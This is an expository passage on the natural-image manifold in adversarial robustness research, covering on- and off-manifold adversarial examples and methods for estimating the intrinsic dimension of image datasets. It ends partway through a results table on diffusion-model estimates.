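# Defining and estimating the natural-image manifold in adversarial robustness research

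## Where natural images lie in pixel space, and why robustness research asks

Many machine-learning researchers use the term "natural-image manifold" for the set of all images that could be photographs of the world. They picture every image as a point in a space of very many dimensions, with the natural images occupying a thin, curved part of that space. The idea is central to research on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives the wrong answer. A classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each image to a class such as "cat" or "stop sign". *It Is All About Data*, a survey of the field by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), begins with a stop sign that a classifier may take for a speed-limit sign after a small change.

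A popular explanation of adversarial examples is that the altered image has left the natural-image manifold, and there is no reason to expect a classifier trained only on natural images to work well there. Testing this requires knowing where natural images lie, and nobody has a formula for that. More than a decade after researchers first reported adversarial examples in deep networks, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still describes them as a phenomenon with "mysterious origins".

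### Images as points

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each holding one number if the image is grey or three if it is in colour. Listed in a fixed order, these numbers are the coordinates of one point in pixel space, the space of all such points. The number of coordinates is the ambient dimension, D. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates. Researchers usually rescale every value to lie between 0 and 1, so that pixel space becomes a D-dimensional cube. Image files store only whole-number levels, typically 256 per value, so the possible images form a finite grid within the cube, but most work in this field treats the levels as continuous.

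A toy case helps. Take a blank 28 by 28 grey-scale image, so that D = 784, and draw one filled disc on it, with grey value 0.5 on a background of 0. Let a and b be the horizontal and vertical position of the disc's centre and r its radius, and give each pixel the value 0.5 times the fraction of its area that the disc covers. Three numbers now fix all 784 coordinates:

x = F(a, b, r)

where F is the drawing rule. The image set of this tiny world (the neutral term for wherever the images lie, whatever its shape) consists of every point that F produces for a disc that fits inside the frame.

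Picking a, b and r at random gives a probability distribution over images. Its support is the smallest closed set that has probability 1, where "closed" means that the set includes its own edge. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) defines the support as the set of points shared by all closed sets of probability 1. If every allowed disc has some chance of turning up, the support is the set of all allowed discs.

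A manifold is a set that looks, near each of its points, like flat space of one fixed dimension, as the Earth's surface looks like a plane to someone standing on it. The discs form a three-dimensional manifold, provided that the radius is never smaller than, say, two pixels, because neighbouring discs differ by small changes in a, b and r, which behave like coordinates in ordinary three-dimensional space. (The set has an edge at the limits of the allowed range, but this makes no difference here.) The intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions in which one can move without leaving the set, so d is three for the discs. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) uses disc images in which the brightness of the disc and of the background also vary, so d is five. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension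 Estimators* (2025) includes a photographic example: 698 pictures of one sculpted face, 64 by 64 pixels each, which differ only in two camera angles and the lighting. Each picture has 4,096 coordinates, but most researchers take the intrinsic dimension to be three.

The manifold is curved. If one image has a disc on the left of the frame and another has a disc on the right, their pixel-by-pixel average lies halfway along the straight line between them. That average shows two faint discs, an image that F never produces.

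Because the manifold is curved, its tangent and normal directions are defined only at a particular image. As the disc moves to the right, the rates at which the pixels change again form a list of 784 numbers, positive along the right-hand rim, negative along the left-hand rim and zero everywhere else. Doing the same for b and r gives two more lists, and all combinations of the three make up the tangent directions at that image. The normal directions are at right angles to every tangent direction and fill the remaining 781 dimensions. Brightening a pixel in an empty corner is a normal direction, since all three lists are zero there. *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, splits pixel space around a real photograph in the same way, and counts as tangent any smooth family of transformations that keeps a natural image natural.

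The tangent directions depend on which images the researcher includes in the set. Brightening the whole disc points mostly out of the three-number set, but the same pixel change is a tangent direction in the five-number set, where brightness may vary.

### The informal case for low dimension

The manifold hypothesis is the claim that natural images, like the discs, lie on or near a manifold whose dimension is far below D. Current papers still use it as a working assumption. *3L-D* (2026), which introduces a dataset of low-light photographs, states it as background and adds that the dimension reflects the number of independent factors of variation in the data. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), Pope, Zhu and colleagues call the hypothesis "controversial", then summarise two arguments for it from the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua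 Bengio and Aaron Courville.

An image whose pixel values are all chosen at random looks like the static on an old television set. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which one keeps drawing random images until a person accepts one as natural. For all practical purposes, that never happens. With 256 levels per value, there are about 10 to the power 7,398 different colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and only a vanishingly small share of them look like anything recognisable.

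The other argument is that small transformations connect natural images to similar ones, much as each disc is connected to the discs around it. Starting from any photograph, one can dim the light a little, raise the contrast or turn an object slightly, and each step gives another plausible photograph close to the last.

Both observations are hard to dispute, but neither establishes that natural images have a low dimension. A set can be rare because its volume is tiny and still have full dimension. For example, the images in the 784-dimensional cube whose pixel values all lie between 0.25 and 0.75 take up 0.5 to the power 784 of the cube's volume, about one part in 10 to the power 236, so random sampling would almost certainly never find one. Yet every pixel can vary freely within that range, so the set has all 784 dimensions.

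The argument from neighbours has a different gap because it gives only a lower bound on d, while the hypothesis needs an upper bound. Each transformation that someone thinks of adds a direction in which natural images can vary, but no one has a complete list. Besides changes in lighting, pose and colour, a photograph of gravel or foliage can change in the placement of each stone or leaf. The existence of neighbours also does not show that all natural images belong to one connected set, or that the number of directions is the same at every image.

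A camera sensor adds a little random error at each pixel, which pushes an image in all D directions at once. Pope and colleagues use the same effect deliberately when they add noise from a cube of a chosen dimension to a dataset, which gives the dataset at least that dimension. Because of camera noise, the support of real photographs, strictly defined, probably has the full ambient dimension, which is a good reason for the words "or near" in the hypothesis. Researchers must also choose how near is near enough, and the value of d can change with that choice.

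Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also offer a less direct argument. With standard methods, the number of examples needed to learn a probability distribution grows exponentially with the dimension, which should make learning the distribution of images hopeless, yet neural networks do it. Their success would be less surprising if images lay near a set of low dimension d, because the exponent would then be d instead of the ambient dimension D. This is decent evidence that images have some structure that networks exploit, but weaker evidence that the structure is a manifold, since other regularities might also reduce the number of examples needed. Pope and colleagues estimated the dimension directly from data, and their estimates for ImageNet, a collection of photographs, fall between 26 and 43, against an ambient dimension of 150,528.

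### Errors inside and outside the image set

An adversarial example can now have a definition. Let f be a classifier, x an image and y its true class. An adversarial example is an image x + δ, where δ is a small change to the pixels, such that f assigns x + δ to a class other than y although the true class is still y. "Small" usually means that δ stays below a limit ε in some Lp norm, a family of ways to measure size. Xiong and colleagues list the usual members:

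- L0 counts how many pixel values changed.
- L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance in pixel space.
- L∞ is the largest change to any one value.

The Lp ball around x contains every image within distance ε of it. Researchers either fix ε and count how often an attack inside the ball succeeds, or look for the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds.

The standard attack searches for the change by computing how the classifier's error on x would grow with each pixel value, moving the pixels a step in the direction of fastest growth, pulling the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeating. Random noise rarely finds such a change. The definition in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) requires adversarial changes to take up a very small volume, since otherwise a few random tries would find one.

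The ball and the image set have very different shapes. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, attack 28 by 28 images with an L∞ limit of 0.3. A ball of that size around one of the discs contains every version of it with speckle that changes each pixel by at most 0.3, but not the same disc moved two pixels sideways, because the move changes some pixels on the rim by the full 0.5. The ball extends in all 784 dimensions, while the set of discs passing through it has only three, and the search described above does not restrict the attack to those three.

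Stutz and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples by whether they stay in the set of natural images. An on-manifold adversarial example is a misclassified image that stays in the set and keeps its true label, while an off-manifold adversarial example lies outside the set. In the on-manifold case, the true label y must remain more probable for the altered image than any other class under the true distribution of images and classes. Without this requirement, called label invariance, the definition would count correct answers as errors when the alteration changes the image's true class.

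Suppose the classifier must label discs "small" if their radius is below five pixels and "large" otherwise. If moving a disc of radius four near a corner makes the classifier label it "large", the moved disc is an on-manifold adversarial example. If adding faint speckle to the disc causes the same error, the speckled disc is an off-manifold adversarial example. If the disc is enlarged to radius six and the classifier labels it "large", the enlarged disc is not an adversarial example, because the label is correct.

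The distinction determines what kind of failure an adversarial example represents. If a classifier gets the disc near the corner wrong, it also gets the discs just around it wrong, because its output normally varies continuously with the pixels. Together these discs have a positive probability, so a large enough test set, drawn in the same way as the training set, would eventually include one. The error is therefore an ordinary test error found by deliberate search, and more training discs are a sensible remedy. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness to such examples "is essentially generalization", the ability to give correct answers on new images from the same source.

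A test set of clean discs, however large, would never contain the speckled one. The training data did not determine how the classifier labels the speckled disc, so accuracy on clean discs does not constrain that label. Training on more clean discs need not help. More suitable remedies include training on speckled images and moving each input back to the image set before classifying it. Where an adversarial example lies therefore bears on whether a robust classifier needs more data of the usual kind or something that such data cannot supply.

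The off-manifold explanation displaced earlier ones. Researchers first attributed adversarial examples to extremely rare pockets in the space of inputs, and then to the nearly linear behaviour of deep networks. By 2018 Stutz and colleagues described the off-manifold explanation as widely accepted, though they also cited studies that cast doubt on it by finding adversarial examples on the manifold. Researchers have since applied the term "manifold" to other spaces. *GeoDetect* (2026), a method for detecting attacks on models that relate images to text, describes adversarial inputs as off-manifold, but its manifold consists of embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model computes from its inputs. An image can have an unusual embedding because of how the network processes it, wherever it lies in pixel space, so a result about embeddings does not settle whether adversarial images lie off the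 manifold in pixel space.

### Descriptions of the image set, and choices that follow

Researchers describe the set of natural images in three ways. The simplest is a single manifold with the same dimension throughout, which Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues adopt as a useful first step even if it is slightly wrong. A common variant, found in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, gives each class its own manifold. The second description allows pieces of different dimensions, either separate or joined. The third replaces the sharp boundary with a probability density over pixel space that is high for ordinary photographs and low for static.

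Without a lower limit on the radius, the set of disc images fits the description with joined pieces, because its dimension varies even though the drawing rule always uses three numbers. A disc that lies wholly inside one pixel produces a single grey dot whose shade depends only on r, not on the disc's position within the pixel, so these images form a piece of dimension one. Tiny discs that straddle the border between two pixels form a piece of dimension two, and larger discs form a piece of dimension three.

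Defining the manifold by a density requires a cutoff. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025), a paper on image generation, defines the manifold as the set of all points whose density is at least ε and counts all other points as off-manifold. Raising ε can exclude images that were on the manifold.

A researcher who wants to say that an adversarial example has left the manifold must first define the set and then choose a way to measure it. The methods disagree even on easy cases. The sculpted face supposedly has three dimensions, but the estimators in the 2025 survey returned values from about 3.5 to about 26. For the discs, one can search over a, b and r for the disc nearest to any given image, but photographs have no drawing rule, so the researcher also needs a trained model or a sample of real images to stand in for the set.

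The remaining choice is how to measure distance, both to decide how far an image is from the set and to decide whether a change was small. Pixel distance is the usual choice, but it gives strange results even on the discs. Two images whose discs have radius four and do not overlap are roughly 5 apart in the L2 norm, whether the discs almost touch or sit at opposite ends of the frame. Adding about 0.18 to every pixel of the first image moves it just as far.

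## Measuring dimension from distances between images

Researchers have to estimate the intrinsic dimension, d, of photographs from a finite collection, and most published estimates are based on counting neighbours. If images lie evenly along a curve, about twice as many fall within distance 2r of a given image as within distance r. On a surface the count grows fourfold, and in a three-dimensional set such as the discs it grows eightfold. The distances from an image to its nearest neighbours can therefore be used to estimate d, even when nobody knows the shape of the set.

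### The Levina-Bickel estimator

The statisticians Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel turned this observation into a formula in 2004. Suppose someone draws N images independently from a d-dimensional manifold. Around one of them, x, take a neighbourhood small enough that the manifold is nearly flat there and the density of images nearly constant. The expected number of other images within distance r of x is then

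c × r^d

where c is an unknown number that absorbs N, the density near x and the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. Levina and Bickel treat the neighbours as a Poisson process, which means that images turn up independently as the radius grows, at a rate equal to the slope of the expected count, c × d × r^(d−1).

The next step is to ask which values of c and d make the observed distances most probable. Let m neighbours lie within radius R of x, at distances T1 to Tm. For a Poisson process, the logarithm of the likelihood is the sum of the log rates at the observed distances minus the expected count within R:

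m log c + m log d + (d − 1)(log T1 + … + log Tm) − c R^d

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = m / R^d, so that the expected count equals the observed one. Doing the same for d and substituting this value of c leaves

m / d = log(R/T1) + … + log(R/Tm)

The density has dropped out. It must be roughly constant near x, but nobody needs to know its value. In practice R is the distance to the kth nearest neighbour, Tk, which leaves k − 1 neighbours inside, and the estimate at x becomes

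d(x) = (k − 1) / [log(Tk/T1) + … + log(Tk/T(k−1))]

Take k = 3 and an image A whose three nearest neighbours lie at distances 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The natural logarithms of 1.0/0.8 and 1.0/0.9 are 0.223 and 0.105, which add up to 0.329, and 2 divided by 0.329 is about 6.1. For an image B with neighbours at 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, the logarithms are 0.693 and 0.223, and the estimate is about 2.2. Neighbours crowded at nearly the same distance indicate a high dimension, because in many dimensions almost all the volume of a ball lies close to its surface. (Some accounts divide by k instead of k − 1. This is correct for a radius fixed in advance with k neighbours inside it, but with R set to Tk it would give 9.1 and 3.3 here.)

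Images A and B could easily come from the same set, since estimates at single images vary widely. Even with 20 neighbours, the Poisson model implies a typical scatter of about a quarter of the true value, which matters for attempts to detect adversarial examples by the local dimension around them. Levina and Bickel averaged the estimates over all images to get one figure for a dataset. For A and B, this gives 4.1. In 2005, David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed averaging the reciprocals and inverting the result. The reciprocals for A and B are 0.164 and 0.458, their mean is 0.311, and the combined estimate is 3.2. Under the Poisson model, the logarithms in the formula have mean 1/d, so the reciprocals are correct on average. The estimates themselves average d × (k − 1)/(k − 2), which is twice the true dimension at k = 3.

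### Two neighbours only, and a measure without neighbours

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator (TwoNN), which Elena Facco and colleagues published in 2017, uses only the distances T1 and T2 from each image x to its two nearest neighbours, because the smallest neighbourhood is the most likely to be flat and evenly filled. If it is, then given T2, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius T2, so the probability that it lies within T2/μ of x is μ^(−d). The ratio T2/T1 therefore exceeds μ for a share μ^(−d) of images. A researcher computes the ratio at every image and plots minus the logarithm of the share of ratios above μ against log μ. The slope is the estimate of d.

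In three dimensions, half of all images have a second-nearest neighbour at least 26% farther away than the nearest. In 26 dimensions, the figure is 2.7%, so the estimate depends on small differences between large distances. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that TwoNN is essentially the Levina-Bickel estimator with k = 2. Both estimate the pointwise dimension, the rate at which the probability inside a small ball around a point x shrinks as the ball shrinks.

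The participation ratio ignores neighbours altogether. It starts from the covariance matrix of the pixel values, whose eigenvalues λ1, λ2 and so on are the variances of the dataset along a set of perpendicular axes, and equals

(λ1 + λ2 + …)² / (λ1² + λ2² + …)

The participation ratio is m if the variance is equal along m axes and zero along the rest. It measures how many straight axes the variance spreads over, which can be larger or smaller than d. Points spread evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2, although a circle is one-dimensional. A flat five-dimensional set with variances of 100, 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a ratio of only about 1.1. Local principal component analysis works in small neighbourhoods and counts the axes whose variance exceeds some threshold, such as 5% of the largest.

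### The 2021 baseline for photographs

Pope and colleagues applied the Levina-Bickel estimator, with MacKay and Ghahramani's averaging, to seven standard datasets. For the largest datasets, they computed the estimate from a random subset of images but searched for each image's neighbours in the whole dataset, which doesn't change the expected result.

| Dataset | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
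|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CelebA (faces) | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

The order of the datasets by estimated dimension looks sensible. Pope and colleagues write that this order does not depend on k, which is true except for CelebA, whose estimate ties with SVHN's at k = 3 and with CIFAR-10's at k = 20.

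The estimates depend on k, and the one for CIFAR-10 doubles between k = 3 and k = 20. Pope and colleagues cite a known trade-off, in which a larger k reduces the scatter but biases the estimate upwards. Much of the change may instead come from the software correcting for bias twice. Multiplying each entry in the table by (k − 1)/(k − 2) gives 26, 28, 28 and 27 for CIFAR-10, and 52, 51, 48 and 45 for ImageNet, while CelebA still rises from 18 to 27. The CIFAR-10 figures would be nearly constant like this if the software divided by k − 2 and also averaged reciprocals, since each step corrects the bias of a plain average. The published formula divides by k − 1, so this is only an inference from the numbers. If it is right, the k = 3 column is about half what the formula would give, and the lower ends of the quoted ranges deserve little weight.

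### Checks on images of known dimension

Because nobody knows the true dimension of ImageNet, Pope and colleagues tested the estimator on artificial images from BigGAN, a generator (a trained network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image). They set most of the 128 entries in the latent code to zero and drew the rest at random. The network consists of linear maps, shifts and operations that replace negative values with zero. None of these can add dimensions, so d is at most the number of free entries. With ten free entries, the estimates for pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, settled around 10. The estimates for pictures of coffee stayed below 10 at every k, which Pope and colleagues take as a sign that these images have fewer than ten dimensions. They may be right, but if any low estimate can be explained this way, the test cannot show that the estimator's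 values are too low.

A wider test, with 10,000 basenji images for each setting, gave the following estimates.

| Free latent entries | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate, k = 3 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 10.5 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Estimate, k = 20 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 31.3 |

At k = 20, the estimates for 4, 8 and 16 free entries exceed the largest mathematically possible value. From 64 entries on, they stop changing as more entries are freed. The experiment cannot show whether the last 64 entries hardly change the images or 10,000 images are too few to reveal their effect.

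The test in which Pope and colleagues added noise from a cube of chosen dimension, here to CIFAR-10 images, is less ambiguous because the noisy images must have at least as many dimensions as the cube. The estimates rose steadily with the cube's dimension but fell far short of it. They lay between 20 and 28, depending on k, with 256 dimensions of noise, and between 136 and 197 with 2,560. Pope and colleagues expected an underestimate and attribute it to a lack of samples. Since a set with at least 256 dimensions can produce an estimate of 28, the estimate for clean CIFAR-10 images may also be well below their true dimension.

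They had better evidence for the ordering of the estimates. Networks trained to distinguish generated basenjis from generated beagles needed more training images to reach a given error when more entries of the generator's input were free to vary, but changing the number of pixels had little effect. In a dataset of printed characters, the estimated dimension rose each time they added another transformation, such as rotation or scaling.

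Pope and colleagues also tried GeoMLE, TwoNN and a graph method, but set all three aside. GeoMLE fits a curve to Levina-Bickel estimates from neighbourhoods of different sizes to correct for curvature and uneven density. The graph method links each image to its neighbours and compares path lengths through the graph with distances on spheres. All three methods worked on low-dimensional cubes, but on the basenji images with ten free entries, GeoMLE and TwoNN gave estimates far too high and the graph method far too low. For CIFAR-10, GeoMLE gave 96, TwoNN 11 and the graph method 7, against 21 from the Levina-Bickel estimator with k = 5. TwoNN also gave a higher dimension for handwritten digits (15) than for the photographs in CIFAR-100 (9), a result Pope and colleagues reject as counterintuitive. Choosing a method partly because its estimates look plausible is understandable when the true dimension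 is unknown, but it leaves the familiar figures for photographs without independent support from the other estimators.

### Uneven density, curvature, noise and resolution

The derivation assumed a flat, evenly filled neighbourhood and no noise. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* reports what happens when these assumptions fail, using synthetic sets of known dimension. The averages below come from 100 repetitions with 2,000 points each. The uneven samples concentrate the points in some regions of the sphere. The noisy samples add a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate of points on a sphere of radius 1.

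| Set | Levina-Bickel | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|
| 5-dimensional sphere, even | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 5-dimensional sphere, uneven | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5-dimensional sphere, noisy | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| 20-dimensional sphere, even | 15.1 | 16.7 |
| 20-dimensional sphere, uneven | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| 20-dimensional sphere, noisy | 19.0 | 22.7 |

Uneven density has little effect on the estimate in five dimensions but lowers it to about six for a 20-dimensional sphere. Photographs surely have uneven density, since plain skies and similar poses are common and cluttered scenes rarely repeat. The Levina-Bickel estimate for the noisy 20-dimensional sphere is nearly right, but only because noise raises it while the high dimension lowers it. With more data, the TwoNN estimate for the noisy five-dimensional sphere got worse, rising from 7.0 at 500 points to 7.8 at 2,000. A denser sample brings nearest neighbours closer together,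 until noise accounts for most of the distance between them.

Shrinking a sphere increases its curvature but did not change the dimension estimates, because the neighbourhoods shrink with the sphere and cover the same share of it. Curvature does affect the estimates when it occurs in many directions or varies from place to place. The discs illustrate why this may be a problem for images. After a disc moves a few pixels sideways, its rim lies on different pixels and the tangent direction is nearly perpendicular to the original one, so the set of disc images is flat only over very small moves. Sharp edges in photographs should have the same effect.

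Larger neighbourhoods reduce the influence of noise but increase that of curvature. Some researchers therefore estimate an "effective dimension" instead of the true d, meaning the number of directions needed to describe the data at a chosen scale. Estimates for photographs are best understood as effective dimensions. In a sample of 50,000 photographs, the nearest neighbours differ by far more than camera noise, so the noise has little effect on the estimate.

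The number of pixels does not in itself affect the estimate, because placing the same set in a larger space leaves all distances unchanged. In the survey's experiments, the estimates stayed constant as the ambient dimension rose from 6 to 50. Shrinking a photograph, however, averages away fine texture and so changes the distances. Pope and colleagues also estimated the dimension of pairs of classes after resizing every image to 32 by 32 pixels. For ImageNet they found between 15 and 22, compared with 26 to 38 for the full dataset at its original resolution and similar k. Using only two classes probably explains a small part of the drop, since the estimates for CIFAR-10, whose images were already 32 by 32, fell by only about an eighth. Dimension estimates for ImageNet should therefore be reported with the image resolution.

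### How many images an estimate needs

In 1992 the mathematical physicists Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle published a rule for the largest dimension that a dataset can reveal. It concerns the correlation dimension, which researchers estimate by counting the pairs of points closer than r and measuring how fast the count grows with r. N points form about N²/2 pairs, and in a d-dimensional set of diameter L, the share of pairs closer than r is roughly (r/L)^d. To see a growth law one needs a range of distances, say from L down to L/10. At r = L/10 the expected number of pairs is N²/2 × 10^(−d), and it has to be at least about one, or there is nothing to count. Ignoring the factor of 2, this gives

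d ≤ 2 log10 N

CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can support a dimension estimate of about 9, which is twice the base-10 logarithm of the number of images. Establishing a dimension of 26 would take about 10^13 images, and establishing ImageNet's 43 would take more than 10^21.

The rule is only a rough guide for neighbour-based estimators. It assumes distances that span a factor of ten, which is a convention suited to fitting a slope. If a range from L down to L/2 were enough, the limit for 50,000 images would rise to about 31. The Levina-Bickel estimator needs no fixed range because it uses the distances to the nearest neighbours, whatever they are. In the BigGAN test, its estimate for 32 free entries reached 28, although the rule allows a dimension of only 8 for 10,000 images.

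The shortage of images also makes neighbourhoods large. If N points fill a d-dimensional ball evenly, a point at the centre typically has its nearest neighbour at N^(−1/d) times the ball's radius. For 50,000 images this is about 3% of the radius when d is 3, but 66% when d is 26. The r^d law then has to hold across the whole set, including its edges. It would hold in a flat, evenly filled ball until the neighbourhood reached the edge, but there is no reason to expect it to hold for photographs at this scale. Where the neighbourhood extends past the edge, the number of neighbours grows more slowly than r^d and the estimate comes out too low.

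Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, raise a more basic objection to speaking of a dataset's dimension. A one-dimensional curve can pass through any finite collection of images, and the images themselves are isolated points, which form a set of dimension zero. Both are manifolds that contain all the data. They seem absurd as models of photographs because the curve would have to twist sharply and would ignore which images are neighbours, but the dataset does not record which images are true neighbours. Binnie and colleagues conclude that only the support of the distribution behind the data has an intrinsic dimension. An estimate is therefore a guess about that support, based on an assumption about how sharply it may bend.

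For manifolds with bounded curvature, the probability that the best possible estimator gets the dimension d wrong falls exponentially with the number of samples N. The sample cannot confirm that the curvature is bounded. Binnie and colleagues study consistent estimators, meaning those that converge to the true d as N grows without limit. For methods with a neighbourhood size k, the known guarantees sometimes require k to grow without limit while k/N shrinks to zero. Such guarantees do not cover a fixed dataset with k = 20.

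### Benchmarks and corrected estimators since 2025

Researchers have long known that neighbour-based estimators underestimate high dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer show that this bias grows sharply with the true dimension, far beyond the modest errors in earlier demonstrations. Several recent papers try to correct it.

*A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two distances as TwoNN, T1 and T2, from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. Under the Poisson model, log(T2/T1) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d, so the average of −log(log(T2/T1)) is log d plus Euler's constant, about 0.577. Ong and colleagues prove that with enough samples this average does not depend on the density, as long as the manifold is smooth and the density stays between two positive limits. For realistic sample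 sizes, they adjust the constant and the slope relating the average to log d by running the method on points from normal distributions of known dimension. Their estimator, L2N2, had an average error of 10.0% on 24 standard synthetic manifolds with 2,500 points each, compared with 11.0% for TwoNN and 16.0% for the Levina-Bickel estimator. Its small advantage over TwoNN widens on spheres of 10 to 40 dimensions, where L2N2 recovered the true dimension and the older methods' errors grew as the dimension rose.

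L2N2 also gave higher estimates than TwoNN for MNIST digits and for CIFAR-100. Ong and colleagues checked the digit estimates by training autoencoders, networks that compress an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction error was about 21% higher with the layer width TwoNN suggested than with the width L2N2 suggested, and widening the layer beyond L2N2's estimate did not help. This is decent evidence that TwoNN's estimate is too low for digits, although a curved set can need a layer wider than its dimension. A closed loop, for example, is one-dimensional, but one number cannot encode it continuously. The estimates for photographs have a weaker basis, because Ong and colleagues tuned the adjustment for them on dimensions from 10 to 40 and so assumed a rough answer before measuring. They also describe estimating dimension from noisy data as partly ill-defined,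 because noise gives the data's support the full ambient dimension.

DANCo, a method from 2014, combines distances with angles. It compares the distances to neighbours and the angles between the directions to them with the values found in simulated balls of each candidate dimension. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) explain in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* that distances tend to underestimate the dimension and angles to overestimate it, so the errors partly cancel. They separate the two contributions and find that uneven contrast distorts both. High-contrast images lie farther from the average image than flat, grey ones, and this affects which images count as neighbours. In a synthetic test with 70 true dimensions and points of very uneven size, DANCo returned 22.8. A correction that discounts shifts in the average angle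 raised the estimate to 66.7, and dividing out the known sizes gave 71.9. When Huang and colleagues evened out the contrast of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the angles moved towards those of the simulated balls, so the same distortion is probably present in real photographs, though the size of the resulting error is unknown.

Benchmarks do not show which estimator to trust. After tests on synthetic manifolds, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* recommends two defaults, TwoNN and a version of local principal component analysis that corrects for curvature. On 6,742 handwritten images of the digit 1, TwoNN gave a dimension of 13 and the corrected local method gave 85. The survey treats 8 to 11 as the plausible range for these digits, but that range comes from earlier estimates, so agreement with it is weak evidence of accuracy. Binnie and colleagues found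 that researchers who tune settings to benchmark sets often overfit, and warn that many estimators may not work well on data they haven't been tested on. Estimates from diffusion models, which use no neighbour distances, are therefore a useful comparison.

Many researchers accept that dimension estimates are too low but still trust comparisons between them. Schulte and Rügamer challenge this for neural networks. They prove that a Lipschitz map, which can increase the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor, cannot increase the pointwise dimension. Almost every layer of a standard network is such a map, yet studies repeatedly find that the estimated dimension rises through the early layers before it falls. The rise must therefore come from changes in the distances, for instance when a layer stretches some directions more than others. Their argument concerns network layers rather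 than pixel datasets, and the generated dog images do support the ordering of simple image sets. Still, two image sets can have the same dimension and different neighbour distances, so estimates of 20 and 30 are weak evidence that the dimensions differ unless the images match in contrast, resolution and number.

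## Measuring dimension with diffusion models

Diffusion models, the networks behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion, give estimates of d that do not rely on neighbour distances. The network is trained on images with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s added to every pixel, and it learns to predict that noise, in units of s, for many values of s. Dividing the best possible prediction by −s gives the score, the gradient of the log density of the noisy images. The noise is necessary because images on a thin set have no density in pixel space, and adding noise gives them one at every point.

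The score at a noisy image z also equals

(m(z) − z) / s²

where m(z) is the average of all clean images that could have turned into z, each weighted by how probable that is. When s is small, only clean images very close to z carry any weight. The average m(z) then lies near the point of the image set closest to z, and the score points back to the set along a normal direction. Suppose z is one of the discs with faint speckle added. The score points towards the same disc without the speckle. A small part of the speckle, however, happens to match the pixel changes of a disc that moves or grows, and nothing in z distinguishes this part from a real difference in position or radius. The score therefore has almost no component in the three tangent directions.

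### Counting the directions that the scores leave out

Stanczuk, Batzolis and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Encode the Intrinsic Dimension of Data Manifolds*, turned this geometry into an estimator. They prove that the score near a smooth, bounded manifold lines up with the direction to the nearest point of the manifold as s goes to zero, provided that the density on the manifold is smooth and nowhere zero. Their algorithm works as follows:

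1. Take an image x and make 4D noisy copies of it at a very low noise level. For a 28 by 28 image this means 3,136 copies.
2. Run the network on every copy and place the resulting score vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix.
3. Compute the singular values of the matrix, which measure how far the score vectors extend along each of D perpendicular directions.
4. Sort the singular values from large to small and find the largest drop between one value and the next. The number of values before the drop is the number of normal directions, and subtracting it from D gives the estimate of d.
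5. Repeat this at many images and keep the largest estimate.

For a disc image and a perfect network, 781 singular values would be large and three close to zero.

Stanczuk and colleagues justify the last step, taking the maximum estimate, by arguing that the estimates can be too low but are very unlikely to be much too high. Curvature and network error tilt some scores out of the normal directions, which makes tangent directions look normal and lowers the estimate. This justification holds only if the image set has the same dimension everywhere. If the dimension varies, the maximum describes the most complex images, and if any estimate is too high, the maximum will pick out that error.

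Their tests used artificial 32 by 32 greyscale images from sets of known dimension. Each image shows k shapes at fixed places. In one family the shapes are squares and only their brightness varies. In the other they are soft blobs and only their widths vary, which makes the set strongly curved. The Levina-Bickel columns give results for 5 and 20 neighbours.

| Image set | True d | Score method | Levina-Bickel, k = 5 | Levina-Bickel, k = 20 |
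|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 squares | 10 | 11 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| 20 squares | 20 | 22 | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| 100 squares | 100 | 100 | 37.7 | 34.4 |
| 10 blobs | 10 | 12 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| 20 blobs | 20 | 21 | 16.3 | 15.8 |
| 100 blobs | 100 | 98 | 39.7 | 35.3 |

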